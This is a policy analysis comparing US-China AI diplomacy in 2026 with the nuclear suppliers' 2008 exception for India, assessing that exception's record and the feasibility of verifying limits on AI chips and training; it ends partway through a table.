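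The September summit produced the only AI commitments that the US and Chinese governments both put in writing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints this passage beside the Chinese State Council's version. The two are almost identical, but the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text keeps the usual term.

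The match between the U.S. and Chinese texts from September has some value, because after the May summit the White House claimed agreement on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). But the September texts do not limit either country's AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. According to *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026), the channel might amount to no more than Bessent and his counterpart phoning each other in a crisis. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) were more positive, because working groups can help stop disputes from escalating.

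Trump's remarks were mixed. Two days before the state dinner for Xi, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. After the meetings, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. China's official line was warmer. Two days after the texts came out, The Express Tribune published *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

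On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. This was probably the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei wrote in November that this accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. So within a week of the summit, Trump seemed to favour something close to Amodei's first step while rejecting the third.

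The talks continued anyway. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, though without a specific definition. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

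The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government included this in a written statement after the summit. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither had explained how it would work.

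The United States had also tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs among several threats to improving relations.

By the end of November, the two powers had promised in writing to talk and to set up an incident channel. The guardrails had been mentioned but not specified, and neither government had published anything resembling a warning sign or a brake. Supporters of a narrow pact can point out that only six months had passed since Beijing, whereas the India exception took more than three years from the first joint statement to the NSG's decision. They can also read Trump's speeches as attacks on global regulation that leave room for a deal between two countries, although the 2 October report makes that reading harder to sustain.

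### Limits that neither side can check

Before the September summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought a deal to keep control of AI would be easy. "This is like a one-page document," he said. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, correctly predicted that the summit would produce little agreement.

Sceptics argue that neither government will accept a limit on its own laboratories if it cannot check the other's. Their best historical example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons in 1972 without any system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. A ban like that restrains only the party that keeps its word, and may leave it worse off than no agreement at all. Violations of an AI agreement could be even harder to detect, because software is easier to hide than a germ factory.

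Rivals have nevertheless reached narrow agreements that held. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After years of arguing over inspections to tell underground tests from earthquakes, they left underground tests out of the ban, and each side monitored the rest with its own instruments. The 2024 declaration on human control of nuclear weapons shows that Washington and Beijing can agree on a brief statement about AI, though it required little of them and neither can check whether the other complies.

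Prescott suggests that even parallel steps by the two governments could reduce the risk. Each would adopt its own guardrails without a joint treaty, so neither would have to admit inspectors, but they would know little about what the other was doing.

The drawback of the 1963 ban was that both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. A first AI pact on the same pattern would cover only what each side can already observe, such as the construction of very large data centres. It would have to leave out most of Wagman's warning signs until outsiders could inspect the laboratories.

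## Whether the exception for India weakened nonproliferation norms

On 6 September 2008, the day the NSG granted India the exception, Kimball called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" and predicted decades of harm. Eighteen years is long enough to check much of what he and other critics expected.

The critics all complained that the suppliers had rewarded a state for staying outside the NPT. Squassoni (2008) wrote in *Missed Opportunity* that India would have many of the treaty's rights and none of its responsibilities. Goldschmidt added, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that Washington had given India general consent to reprocess the nuclear material it bought. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a pacifist organisation, also opposed the exception. As early as 2006, Robert Einhorn, a former American official, had judged in a text published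 by the think tank CSIS that the deal gave the Indians "virtually all that they wanted" while the American gains were mostly speculative.

Supporters never denied that India got the trade without joining the treaty. The dispute was about what would follow, and the critics' warnings amount to four predictions:

- India's political promises would prove weaker than the legal duties of treaty members.
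- Imported fuel would free Indian uranium for bombs, and Pakistan would respond by building more of its own.
- Other outsiders would want exceptions, and other suppliers would want to grant them.
- States inside the treaty would lose faith in a bargain that an outsider had improved on.

### What became of India's promises

India kept its promise on reactor inspections, though it started late. *Nuclear separation plan* (Varadarajan, 2006) sets out India's schedule for bringing 14 reactors under safeguards between 2006 and 2014. The annex to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) records when India offered each one. The first eight went on the list in October 2009, up to three years late, because India had signed the safeguards agreement only that February. After that, India was on time or early. Two reactors at Kakrapar, due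 in 2012, went on the list in December 2010, and the last two, at Narora, followed on 12 December 2014.

Once all 14 reactors were on the list, India had met the forecast that 65% of its reactor capacity would be under safeguards. India added six newer reactors to the list between 2017 and 2019, including four of Indian design that no foreign supplier could have insisted on inspecting. Eastern Mirror's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* gives India's current total as 24 operating reactors with 8.78 gigawatts of capacity. The eight power reactors that India kept closed to inspectors have about 2.4 gigawatts, so roughly 73% of capacity is now open to inspection. The increase since 2014 came entirely from new reactors, as India has not opened any of those eight to inspectors.

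John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, has written the most detailed criticism of what those inspections achieve. *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive* (Carlson, 2015) explains that India may use safeguarded material in plants that are normally closed to inspectors and, in specified circumstances, may use it to make unsafeguarded plutonium. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states may not mix safeguarded and unsafeguarded material in this way. *India's Nuclear Safeguards* (Carlson, 2018) describes an "unverified grey zone" between civilian and military material and concludes that inspectors cannot rule out a military benefit from safeguarded material.

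The IAEA concluded that safeguarded items in India stayed in peaceful activities in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That conclusion covers only the safeguarded items, while Carlson asked what India's unsafeguarded plants might gain from them, so the two don't contradict each other.

It is also unclear whether the inspections are permanent. Carlson counted it in India's favour that a listed facility could never be removed from the list. But in December 2018 a minister assured parliament that the agreement has "adequate provisions for termination" of safeguards on a facility (*Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards*, India's Department of Atomic Energy, 2018), without saying who would decide to end them.

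India's clearest failure was over the Additional Protocol. In 2005, and again in its 2007 agreement with Washington, India promised to apply one to its civilian facilities. Carlson found that the protocol the IAEA published in July 2014 does not apply to any facilities, which makes it weaker than even the Chinese and Russian ones. He called this a "blatant dishonoring of a specific commitment". India has put a larger share of its facilities under safeguards than China or Russia, and the IAEA inspects all of India's safeguarded facilities. Carlson accepts both points, which India's defenders can cite, but India had promised the inspections and the protocol together.

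India has also kept its 1998 moratorium on nuclear tests, but the exception is probably not the reason. The moratorium was already ten years old when India received the exception in 2008, and Pakistan, which received no exception, has not tested since 1998 either. When Carlson wrote in 2015, India still had not signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and would not host the four monitoring stations that the treaty's negotiators had planned for its territory.

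India's promise to work towards a treaty on fissile material has not required it to give up anything, because no such treaty exists. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) lists India, Pakistan and Israel among the states still producing fissile material for military use.

The defenders have a stronger case on export controls. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological exports in 2018. All three admit members by consensus, so every existing member either accepted India's controls as adequate or decided not to object. China, which belongs to none of the three, had no vote. Carlson had written in 2015 that the effectiveness of India's export controls was still unclear.

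Kimball had objected that political promises are no substitute for legal obligations. But the moratorium has held without legal force, while the Additional Protocol, a legal agreement, contains very little. The precision of each promise and what India gained by keeping it explain this record better than legal status does. The separation plan specified reactors and years, and each listed reactor could receive foreign fuel. The promise of a protocol did not specify which sites inspectors could visit or what powers they would have. India and the IAEA were still negotiating the text when the NSG opened the trade, so India no longer needed a strong protocol to get its exception.

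### Uranium, plutonium and warheads

The critics reasoned that once imported fuel was running the inspected reactors, India could save its own scarce uranium for the eight closed to inspectors. A reactor of this type makes weapon-grade plutonium if its operators remove the fuel early, before too many unwanted isotopes build up. Doing so uses much more uranium, which is hard for a country short of fuel to sustain. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, assessed how much extra plutonium India could make this way if the deal relieved its shortage.

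Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War*, answered that India was not trying to build the largest arsenal it could. It was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, far below its capacity. It also had enough uranium, with reserves of about 78,000 tonnes. Tellis calculated that if India used a quarter of the core of each power reactor closed to inspectors for weapons work for the rest of the reactors' lives, it would get enough plutonium for more than 2,000 additional warheads. All of India's reactors together would then need at most about 36,000 tonnes of uranium.

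However, India did not have enough capacity to mine and mill the uranium it needed. Tellis acknowledged this shortage but expected India to fix it without foreign help. The two sides therefore disagreed less than it seemed. Imports could, for some years, ease India's choice between using uranium for electricity and using it for bombs, and the two sides disagreed about whether India would take advantage of this.

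Warhead estimates from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI seem at first to favour the critics. The table compares the estimates in *World nuclear forces, 2008* (Kile, Fedchenko and Kristensen, 2008) with those in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The plutonium figures for 2006 come from *Global stocks of fissile materials, 2007* (Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues). The latest weapon-grade figure is an estimate used by the Federation of American Scientists, as reported in The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026).

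| | Before the exception | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Indian warheads | 60–70 (January 2008) | About 190 (January 2026) |
| Pakistani warheads | About 60 (January 2008) | About 170 (January 2026) |
| Chinese warheads | About 176 (January 2008) | About 620 (January 2026) |
| India's weapon-grade plutonium | 650 kg, ± 130 kg (end of 2006) | 730 kg, ± 170 kg (start of 2026) |
| India's separated reactor-grade plutonium | 5.4 tonnes (end of 2006) | About 10 tonnes (start of 2025) |

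India's arsenal nearly tripled after the exception, but India did not need foreign uranium for that because it already had plenty of spare plutonium. The Federation of American Scientists assumes four kilograms per warhead, so India's 650 kilograms were enough for about 160 warheads, and it had assembled fewer than half that number. Building 190 would take 760 kilograms, or 110 more. According to Feiveson and colleagues, India was making about 30 kilograms a year before the exception, so it could have produced the difference in under four years.

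The two reactors that made this plutonium, CIRUS and Dhruva, also used very little uranium, roughly 1,000 tonnes over their whole lives by Tellis's estimate. In any shortage, an Indian government that cared about its arsenal could have supplied them first and let the power stations run short, which is more or less what Mukherjee described to parliament in 2008.

The small rise in the plutonium estimates doesn't show that production stopped, because the margins of error overlap and analysts use different methods. *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* gave 648 kilograms for 2008, while the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), an American research group, gave a middle estimate of only 550 kilograms for the end of 2014. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* still attributes all of India's weapon-grade plutonium to CIRUS and Dhruva. Its estimates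 show no sign that India has used the eight power reactors closed to inspectors to make plutonium for bombs, which was what critics feared most.

The critics have a stronger argument in the reactor-grade plutonium that India has separated from the spent fuel of power reactors closed to inspectors. Only about 0.4 tonnes of India's reactor-grade plutonium is under safeguards. The panel estimates the rest at 9.9 tonnes, give or take more than five tonnes, and calls it a strategic stockpile that could help India produce more unsafeguarded plutonium. India intends it mainly as fuel for breeder reactors, which are also closed to inspectors. India's reprocessing plants have worked poorly, as the Carnegie Endowment (2016) pointed out in response to larger claims about India's potential. Still, foreign fuel may have helped India build up a reserve for a bigger arsenal later, even if it contributed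 little to the present one. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the reserve came from uranium that imports had freed.

Kimball had also predicted that Pakistan would follow suit, and its arsenal grew almost as fast as India's. But at the end of 2007, nine months before the NSG's decision, Pakistan already had one plutonium production reactor at Khushab and two more under construction, according to Feiveson and colleagues. The decision cannot have started that expansion, though Bush and Singh's 2005 announcement may have encouraged Pakistan to continue it. India also had China to consider. Over the past decade, Kristensen and Korda write, India has put more resources into longer-range weapons that seem intended for China, whose own arsenal has more than tripled.

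### China's reactors for Pakistan

The third prediction looked right within months. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and had a contract for a second. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) cites people who were present as saying that China listed its remaining planned exports to Pakistan and said it would sell no power reactors beyond those two. Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards, so the NSG's rule prohibited any new sale.

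By late 2008 China and Pakistan were planning two more reactors at the site, despite American objections, according to an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. In early 2010 Hibbs saw both reactors listed among the Chinese state nuclear company's projects on a display panel at an exhibition in Beijing. When the United States and other members asked about them at the NSG's meeting in New Zealand that June, Chinese officials answered only that their exports would follow the group's guidelines. Horner's *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead* reported that the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the two reactors in March 2011. Before the next NSG meeting, Washington and other governments urged China to ask for the group's approval, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, but China did not seek an exception.

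China claimed instead that the sale was exempt because it came from an agreement that predated China's membership, an argument known as grandfathering. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* traced the claim to a 1985 accord, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson cited a 2003 agreement, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats. In 2016 Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* quoted the Arms Control Association's view that the 2003 exemption covered only the first two reactors. By then, a senior official had reportedly confirmed that China was involved in as many as six nuclear power projects in Pakistan, including two reactors at Karachi, according to the Indian defence institute IDSA.

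Defenders of the exception reply first that China had its own reason to help Pakistan, which analysts generally think was to contain India, and that it had been selling Pakistan reactors since 1991. Second, grandfathering was an established practice. Russia built the first reactors at Kudankulam in India under a 1988 agreement, four years before the NSG adopted the full-scope rule. Third, China said its sales fell outside the rule and never argued that the India exception permitted them, which suggests that it still thought the rule worth respecting in public.

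All three replies are sound, and the exception probably did not cause the sales, but it made them harder to oppose. China had gone along with the exception while telling the group that it favoured "non-discrimination", and Pakistan was soon asking for the same trading rights as India. Hibbs wrote that the American deal with India was a "game changer" for both countries. The United States was also in a weak position to defend the full-scope rule because it had just persuaded the group to set it aside for a friendly country.

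By December 2011 the NSG had still not worked out a response, according to *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011), which reports on a workshop for 75 experts, including officials from 30 member governments. The experts could not agree whether the India exception was a one-off or the start of a new policy of drawing in every state with nuclear goods to sell. Some thought that stopping a small amount of trade would not justify the trouble of negotiating an exception for Pakistan.

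### Harm to the rule, the group and the region

The fourth prediction is the hardest to test. No state left the NPT in the ten years after the exception. North Korea had announced its withdrawal in January 2003, well before Bush and Singh's joint statement. Pakistan complained the most about India's treatment, but it had never joined the treaty and was asking for trade, so its complaint is weak evidence of whether members were tempted to leave.

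Staying in the treaty is weak evidence of trust, however. A state that leaves invites suspicion and perhaps sanctions, so an unhappy member is more likely to stay and refuse new duties. Carlson wrote in 2015 that many people saw India's position as damaging to the NPT. His remark is evidence of what specialists thought, but governments may have had other reasons for refusing any new duties.

Harm to the rule itself is easiest to show. The members waived full-scope safeguards for India, and China then broke the rule for Pakistan, or at least stretched an exemption well beyond what others had understood it to allow. Some suppliers also relaxed their own standards. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and the European Union normally track the nuclear material they export, but India refused to allow this and delayed its arrangements with Washington for years over it. According to Carlson,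 officials seemed to have settled the dispute in 2015 by planning to sell India American fuel only in finished form, for American-built reactors.

Kimball had expected most suppliers to hold back from full trade with India, but by mid-2015, ten countries, including Canada, had nuclear cooperation agreements in force with it. Even so, the rule still applied to everyone else, and no other country received a formal exception in the following decade.

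The exception damaged trust in the NSG, but this harm is harder to separate from other causes. The group could not agree on what to do about China. Even without the exception, its consensus rule would have made agreement difficult, and it might still have failed to stop China, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, from supplying its ally Pakistan. But the exception did give China and Pakistan an easy answer to anyone who accused them of double standards.

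South Asia is more dangerous than in 2008. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades, and India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. But both sides took care to keep the fighting conventional, and their quarrel is much older than the nuclear deal. China's reactor sales to Pakistan damaged the rule, but they did not give Pakistan an uninspected source of plutonium, because the reactors are under IAEA safeguards.

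Nobody can know what would have happened if the NSG had refused. India might have faced a longer uranium shortage and eventually offered more. Or it might have opened new mines, kept more of its reactors closed and stayed out of the other export control groups. Someone could accept all the figures on reactors, plutonium and warheads and still side with either Carlson, who compared India with the recognised nuclear powers, or Rice, who compared it with India before the deal, when it had few obligations. The critics were largely right that the exception would weaken the rule, but their predictions about bombs have so far been largely wrong.

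### An exception to a rule that is still new

In 2008 the NPT was 40 years old and had about 190 members. Rules for frontier AI are a few years old at most, and few governments have accepted binding ones. These differences would make an exception to AI rules more damaging in one way and less damaging in another.

An exception is unfair to states that gave something up because they relied on the rule. More than 180 states had renounced nuclear weapons, and many had accepted full-scope safeguards as a condition of nuclear trade. India then got the trade without accepting those safeguards. No government has given up frontier AI in return for chips, so an exception made today would be unfair to hardly anyone. The unfairness grows as a rule gets older and more states make sacrifices for it.

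An exception also affects what states expect the club to do next, and the effect is larger when the rule is new. Suppose a government predicts the club's behaviour from its record using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of past exceptions and divides by the number of past cases plus two. If the club has enforced its rule 20 times and then makes one exception, the estimated chance of another rises from 1 in 22 to 2 in 23, or from about 5% to 9%. If the club had enforced the rule only once, the same exception would raise the estimate from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. Real governments also consider the reasons for a decision and who benefits, but a club with a short record can offer little other evidence of how it will act.

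The worst time for an exception is therefore probably soon after the club begins work, when the first members have just accepted inspections or limits and have seen almost no enforcement. Before the rules exist, the founders can write an outsider's terms into them as a category open to any state in the same position, instead of granting an exception later. The groups that signed in Paris and San Francisco are still at this stage, with no binding safety rule.

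The nuclear comparison is also limited because AI rules would restrict different things. The NPT is mainly about possession, and most states have agreed never to have nuclear weapons. Hardly any state wants to renounce advanced AI, which companies sell for everyday work, so AI rules will mostly concern how developers train, test and guard their models. If a club excused an outside power from a testing duty, other states might well question why their own companies should pay for the tests, but they would not be reconsidering a decision to give up the technology, since they had never made one.

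Imitation by other suppliers could be less of a problem for an AI regime at first. China could respond to the India exception because it had reactors to sell and an ally that wanted them. Only a few companies make the best AI chips, and if their governments act together, no other member can arrange a rival exception on the same scale. China could still sell its own chips to states that the regime had turned away. And if one supplier government made an exception for a friend, the others would have the same excuse that China had.

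An AI club could avoid one of the NSG's mistakes fairly easily. The NSG's members let China join in 2004 while it still had earlier deals to complete, and they later disagreed with China about which sales those deals covered. Outsiders could not settle the question either, because the group's proceedings are confidential. Governments that join an AI club will also have existing contracts for chips and data centres. The club could require each government to list those contracts publicly, with quantities and end dates, on the day it joins, and treat anything not on the list as a new sale.

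## Whether an outside power's commitments could be verified

A government's public list of its chips and contracts is useful only if others can check it. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause as well.

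In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement and identify three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding chips that a state has not declared, and making sure that known chips are used within the rules. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, though most proposals focus more on known chips.

### Counting the chips

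A state would begin by declaring its data centres, with the number, type and serial numbers of the chips in each. The club would check the declaration against the records of the companies that made, shipped and sold the chips. So few companies make advanced chips that this check should catch a large omission. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think more work would leave about a million unaccounted for. A state might still hide 100,000 chips among that million.

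The declaration would reveal what the state buys and from whom. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as fairly well established but not very effective, because people can forge invoices and chips may pass through several resellers. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That is equivalent to nearly 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Foreign sales records also omit chips that a state makes for itself, as China does.

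Inspectors could then visit the declared facilities and compare serial numbers, and they would need to check only a random sample of chips. If 2% of the chips at a site are missing or fake, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 150 chips. Inspectors would see the site's size and layout but would not need to see what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible today. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which add destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

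A chip with the right serial number may still be a fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers after the real ones had left for China. Inspectors can guard against this by switching a chip on and having it sign a message with the secret key that its manufacturer built in.

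The same key can also be used to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends a message, the chip signs a reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip is. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Engineers have made a rudimentary version work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing one for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. In March 2026 a House of Representatives committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

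Location checks reveal little about the owner's work, but they fail while chips are in transit. An owner can also make the result less precise by rerouting traffic, and anyone who extracts a chip's key can answer the check from another location. An exception on the Indian model would also be hard to verify, because a military data centre may be only a few kilometres from a civilian one. To tell them apart, the club would need its own servers nearby, which the state would have to allow.

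Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Nobody has tried this for export controls. It might work with companies that want to keep buying chips, but a rival government would probably refuse.

### Checking what the chips do

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used to train a forbidden model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that each data centre record the jobs its chips run and that inspectors test those records. The operator would then have to show that the chip-hours unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

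Inspectors would test the records by re-running parts of the training. During training, the developer would regularly save a copy of the model's weights and file a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. It would also file fingerprints of the training data and the program. Inspectors would later choose some stretches of training at random, repeat the calculation from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The developer could not alter the records afterwards without being detected, because the fingerprints would already be on file. If 1% of the stretches were false, re-running 300 of them would expose at least one with a probability of about 95%.

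Repeating the same computation can give slightly different results even when no one cheats, because chips may round numbers differently, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses this problem for companies that pay someone else to train or run a model. Its method splits the work into blocks that the customer can re-run separately inside secure hardware, and accepts small numerical differences. A hostile government would be harder to check than a careless supplier, and might try to hide violations within the tolerance.

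The state would also have to hand over its code, training data and weights for the test. Scher and Thiergart would re-run the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Re-running can't catch work that the operator never recorded, which would show up only as missing chip-hours.

Some newer designs are meant to collect evidence without relying on the other side's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world at the data centre's main connection. The operator would then find it hard to deny what had gone in or out. The paper acknowledges that the method covers only clusters that inspectors know about.

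Engineers have started building verification equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is making a pilot system for re-running work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with taps that copy the network traffic. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Both projects are tiny compared with a frontier data centre, which has hundreds of thousands of chips, but the second is the kind of test a suspicious government would want to see.

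A cruder method would limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can still answer users' questions, because text is small enough to send over the slow link. But groups that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with one trillion parameters, one full set of corrections is about two terabytes and would take more than three weeks to send at one megabyte a second. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The method becomes less reliable as researchers learn to train models with less communication, and it would not stop an existing model from carrying out dangerous research.

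Cryptographers have proposed proving mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing the computation itself. These proofs take a lot of extra computing, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that engineers still have to solve to make them practical.

### Chips that limit their own use

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the checks into the hardware. A secure "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared job, control which other chips the AI chip connects to, or stop it from working without a valid licence. The owner would then have to disclose only whether the chip had followed the rules.

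An outside power would worry about who designed the guarantee processor. Commentators have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. A hidden flaw in a licensing system could let one country restrict another's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor and install both, so that the device locks if the processors disagree. They think this might raise the extra cost from around 5% to 10%, which buyers could probably afford. The two blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps one enclosure nested inside another.

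Inspectors also have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. Training a large model in secret would take many more devices than that, so the state would almost certainly get caught. But stealing a model might take only one compromised device, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

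This technology is still mostly a design. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could develop and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) bases part of its plan for a worldwide "pause button" on similar features, but concedes that those that require hardware changes are not ready.

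### Evaluators and whistleblowers

People inside a company can notice things that counting chips would not reveal, such as a safety test that managers decided to skip. Amodei sees embedded evaluators with an employee's access as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic already works with some, but this method is in use only where a company has invited evaluators in.

Embedded evaluators require more disclosure than any other method here. They can still miss a project that managers hide from them, or lose their independence after years among the same colleagues. A company might also give them a less dangerous model than the one it uses. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose running the evaluation in a sealed part of a chip, which can confirm that the weights match those in use without showing them to either side. They doubt that today's chips could resist a determined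 government.

Placing evaluators inside laboratories is harder between rivals. An American evaluator in an American laboratory works under American secrecy law, but security services would treat an American in a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese evaluator in an American one, as a likely spy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, however, argues that unapproved training would be extremely hard to conceal from inspectors who work beside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them about their jobs and examine the equipment by hand. That is plausible for the buildings that inspectors can enter. Both governments might find inspectors from a third country easier to accept.

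Whistleblowers are one of the few sources that could expose both secret sites and false records at declared ones. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of rule. The state doesn't have to open any building, but it has to let its citizens talk to foreigners about sensitive work without punishing them afterwards. Governments often do punish them. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper details and photographs of the country's weapons programme. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The MIRI draft's offer of asylum would have helped him only if he had reached a safe country first.

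### Looking from outside

Satellites can observe an outside power's data centres without its permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and is cooled by towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all those below. They stress that the 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

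Researchers can also estimate how powerful a site is. In *Our latest work*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. But a state could try to hide a site by disguising its cooling or building it underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they consider the larger one difficult to conceal.

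Pictures of a building don't show what its computers are doing. Spies and hackers might find out, but their governments often cannot publish the evidence without exposing the source. Other members would then have to take an accusation on trust, and many remember that American intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2003 was wrong.

### What checks on civilian sites are worth

India's separation plan promised inspections of 65% of its reactor capacity and kept the rest closed. If an outside power with computing capacity equal to 5 million H100s opened the same share to inspection, it would keep 1.75 million chips closed. That is almost 9% of the world's 20.2 million chips, not far below the 10% to 15% of operating AI capacity that OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

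An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job uses about 40% of that. The time that the closed chips would need is the size of the training run divided by their combined speed:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.75 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 714,000 seconds, or a little over eight days.

Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and is still the largest run known to Epoch AI. The largest models of 2026 probably took more. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos and for another model called Spud.

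But many strong models need far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the same forum, Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training. backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's very largest models used more.

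| Share of chips declared | Chips left closed | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ | Time for 10²⁷ |
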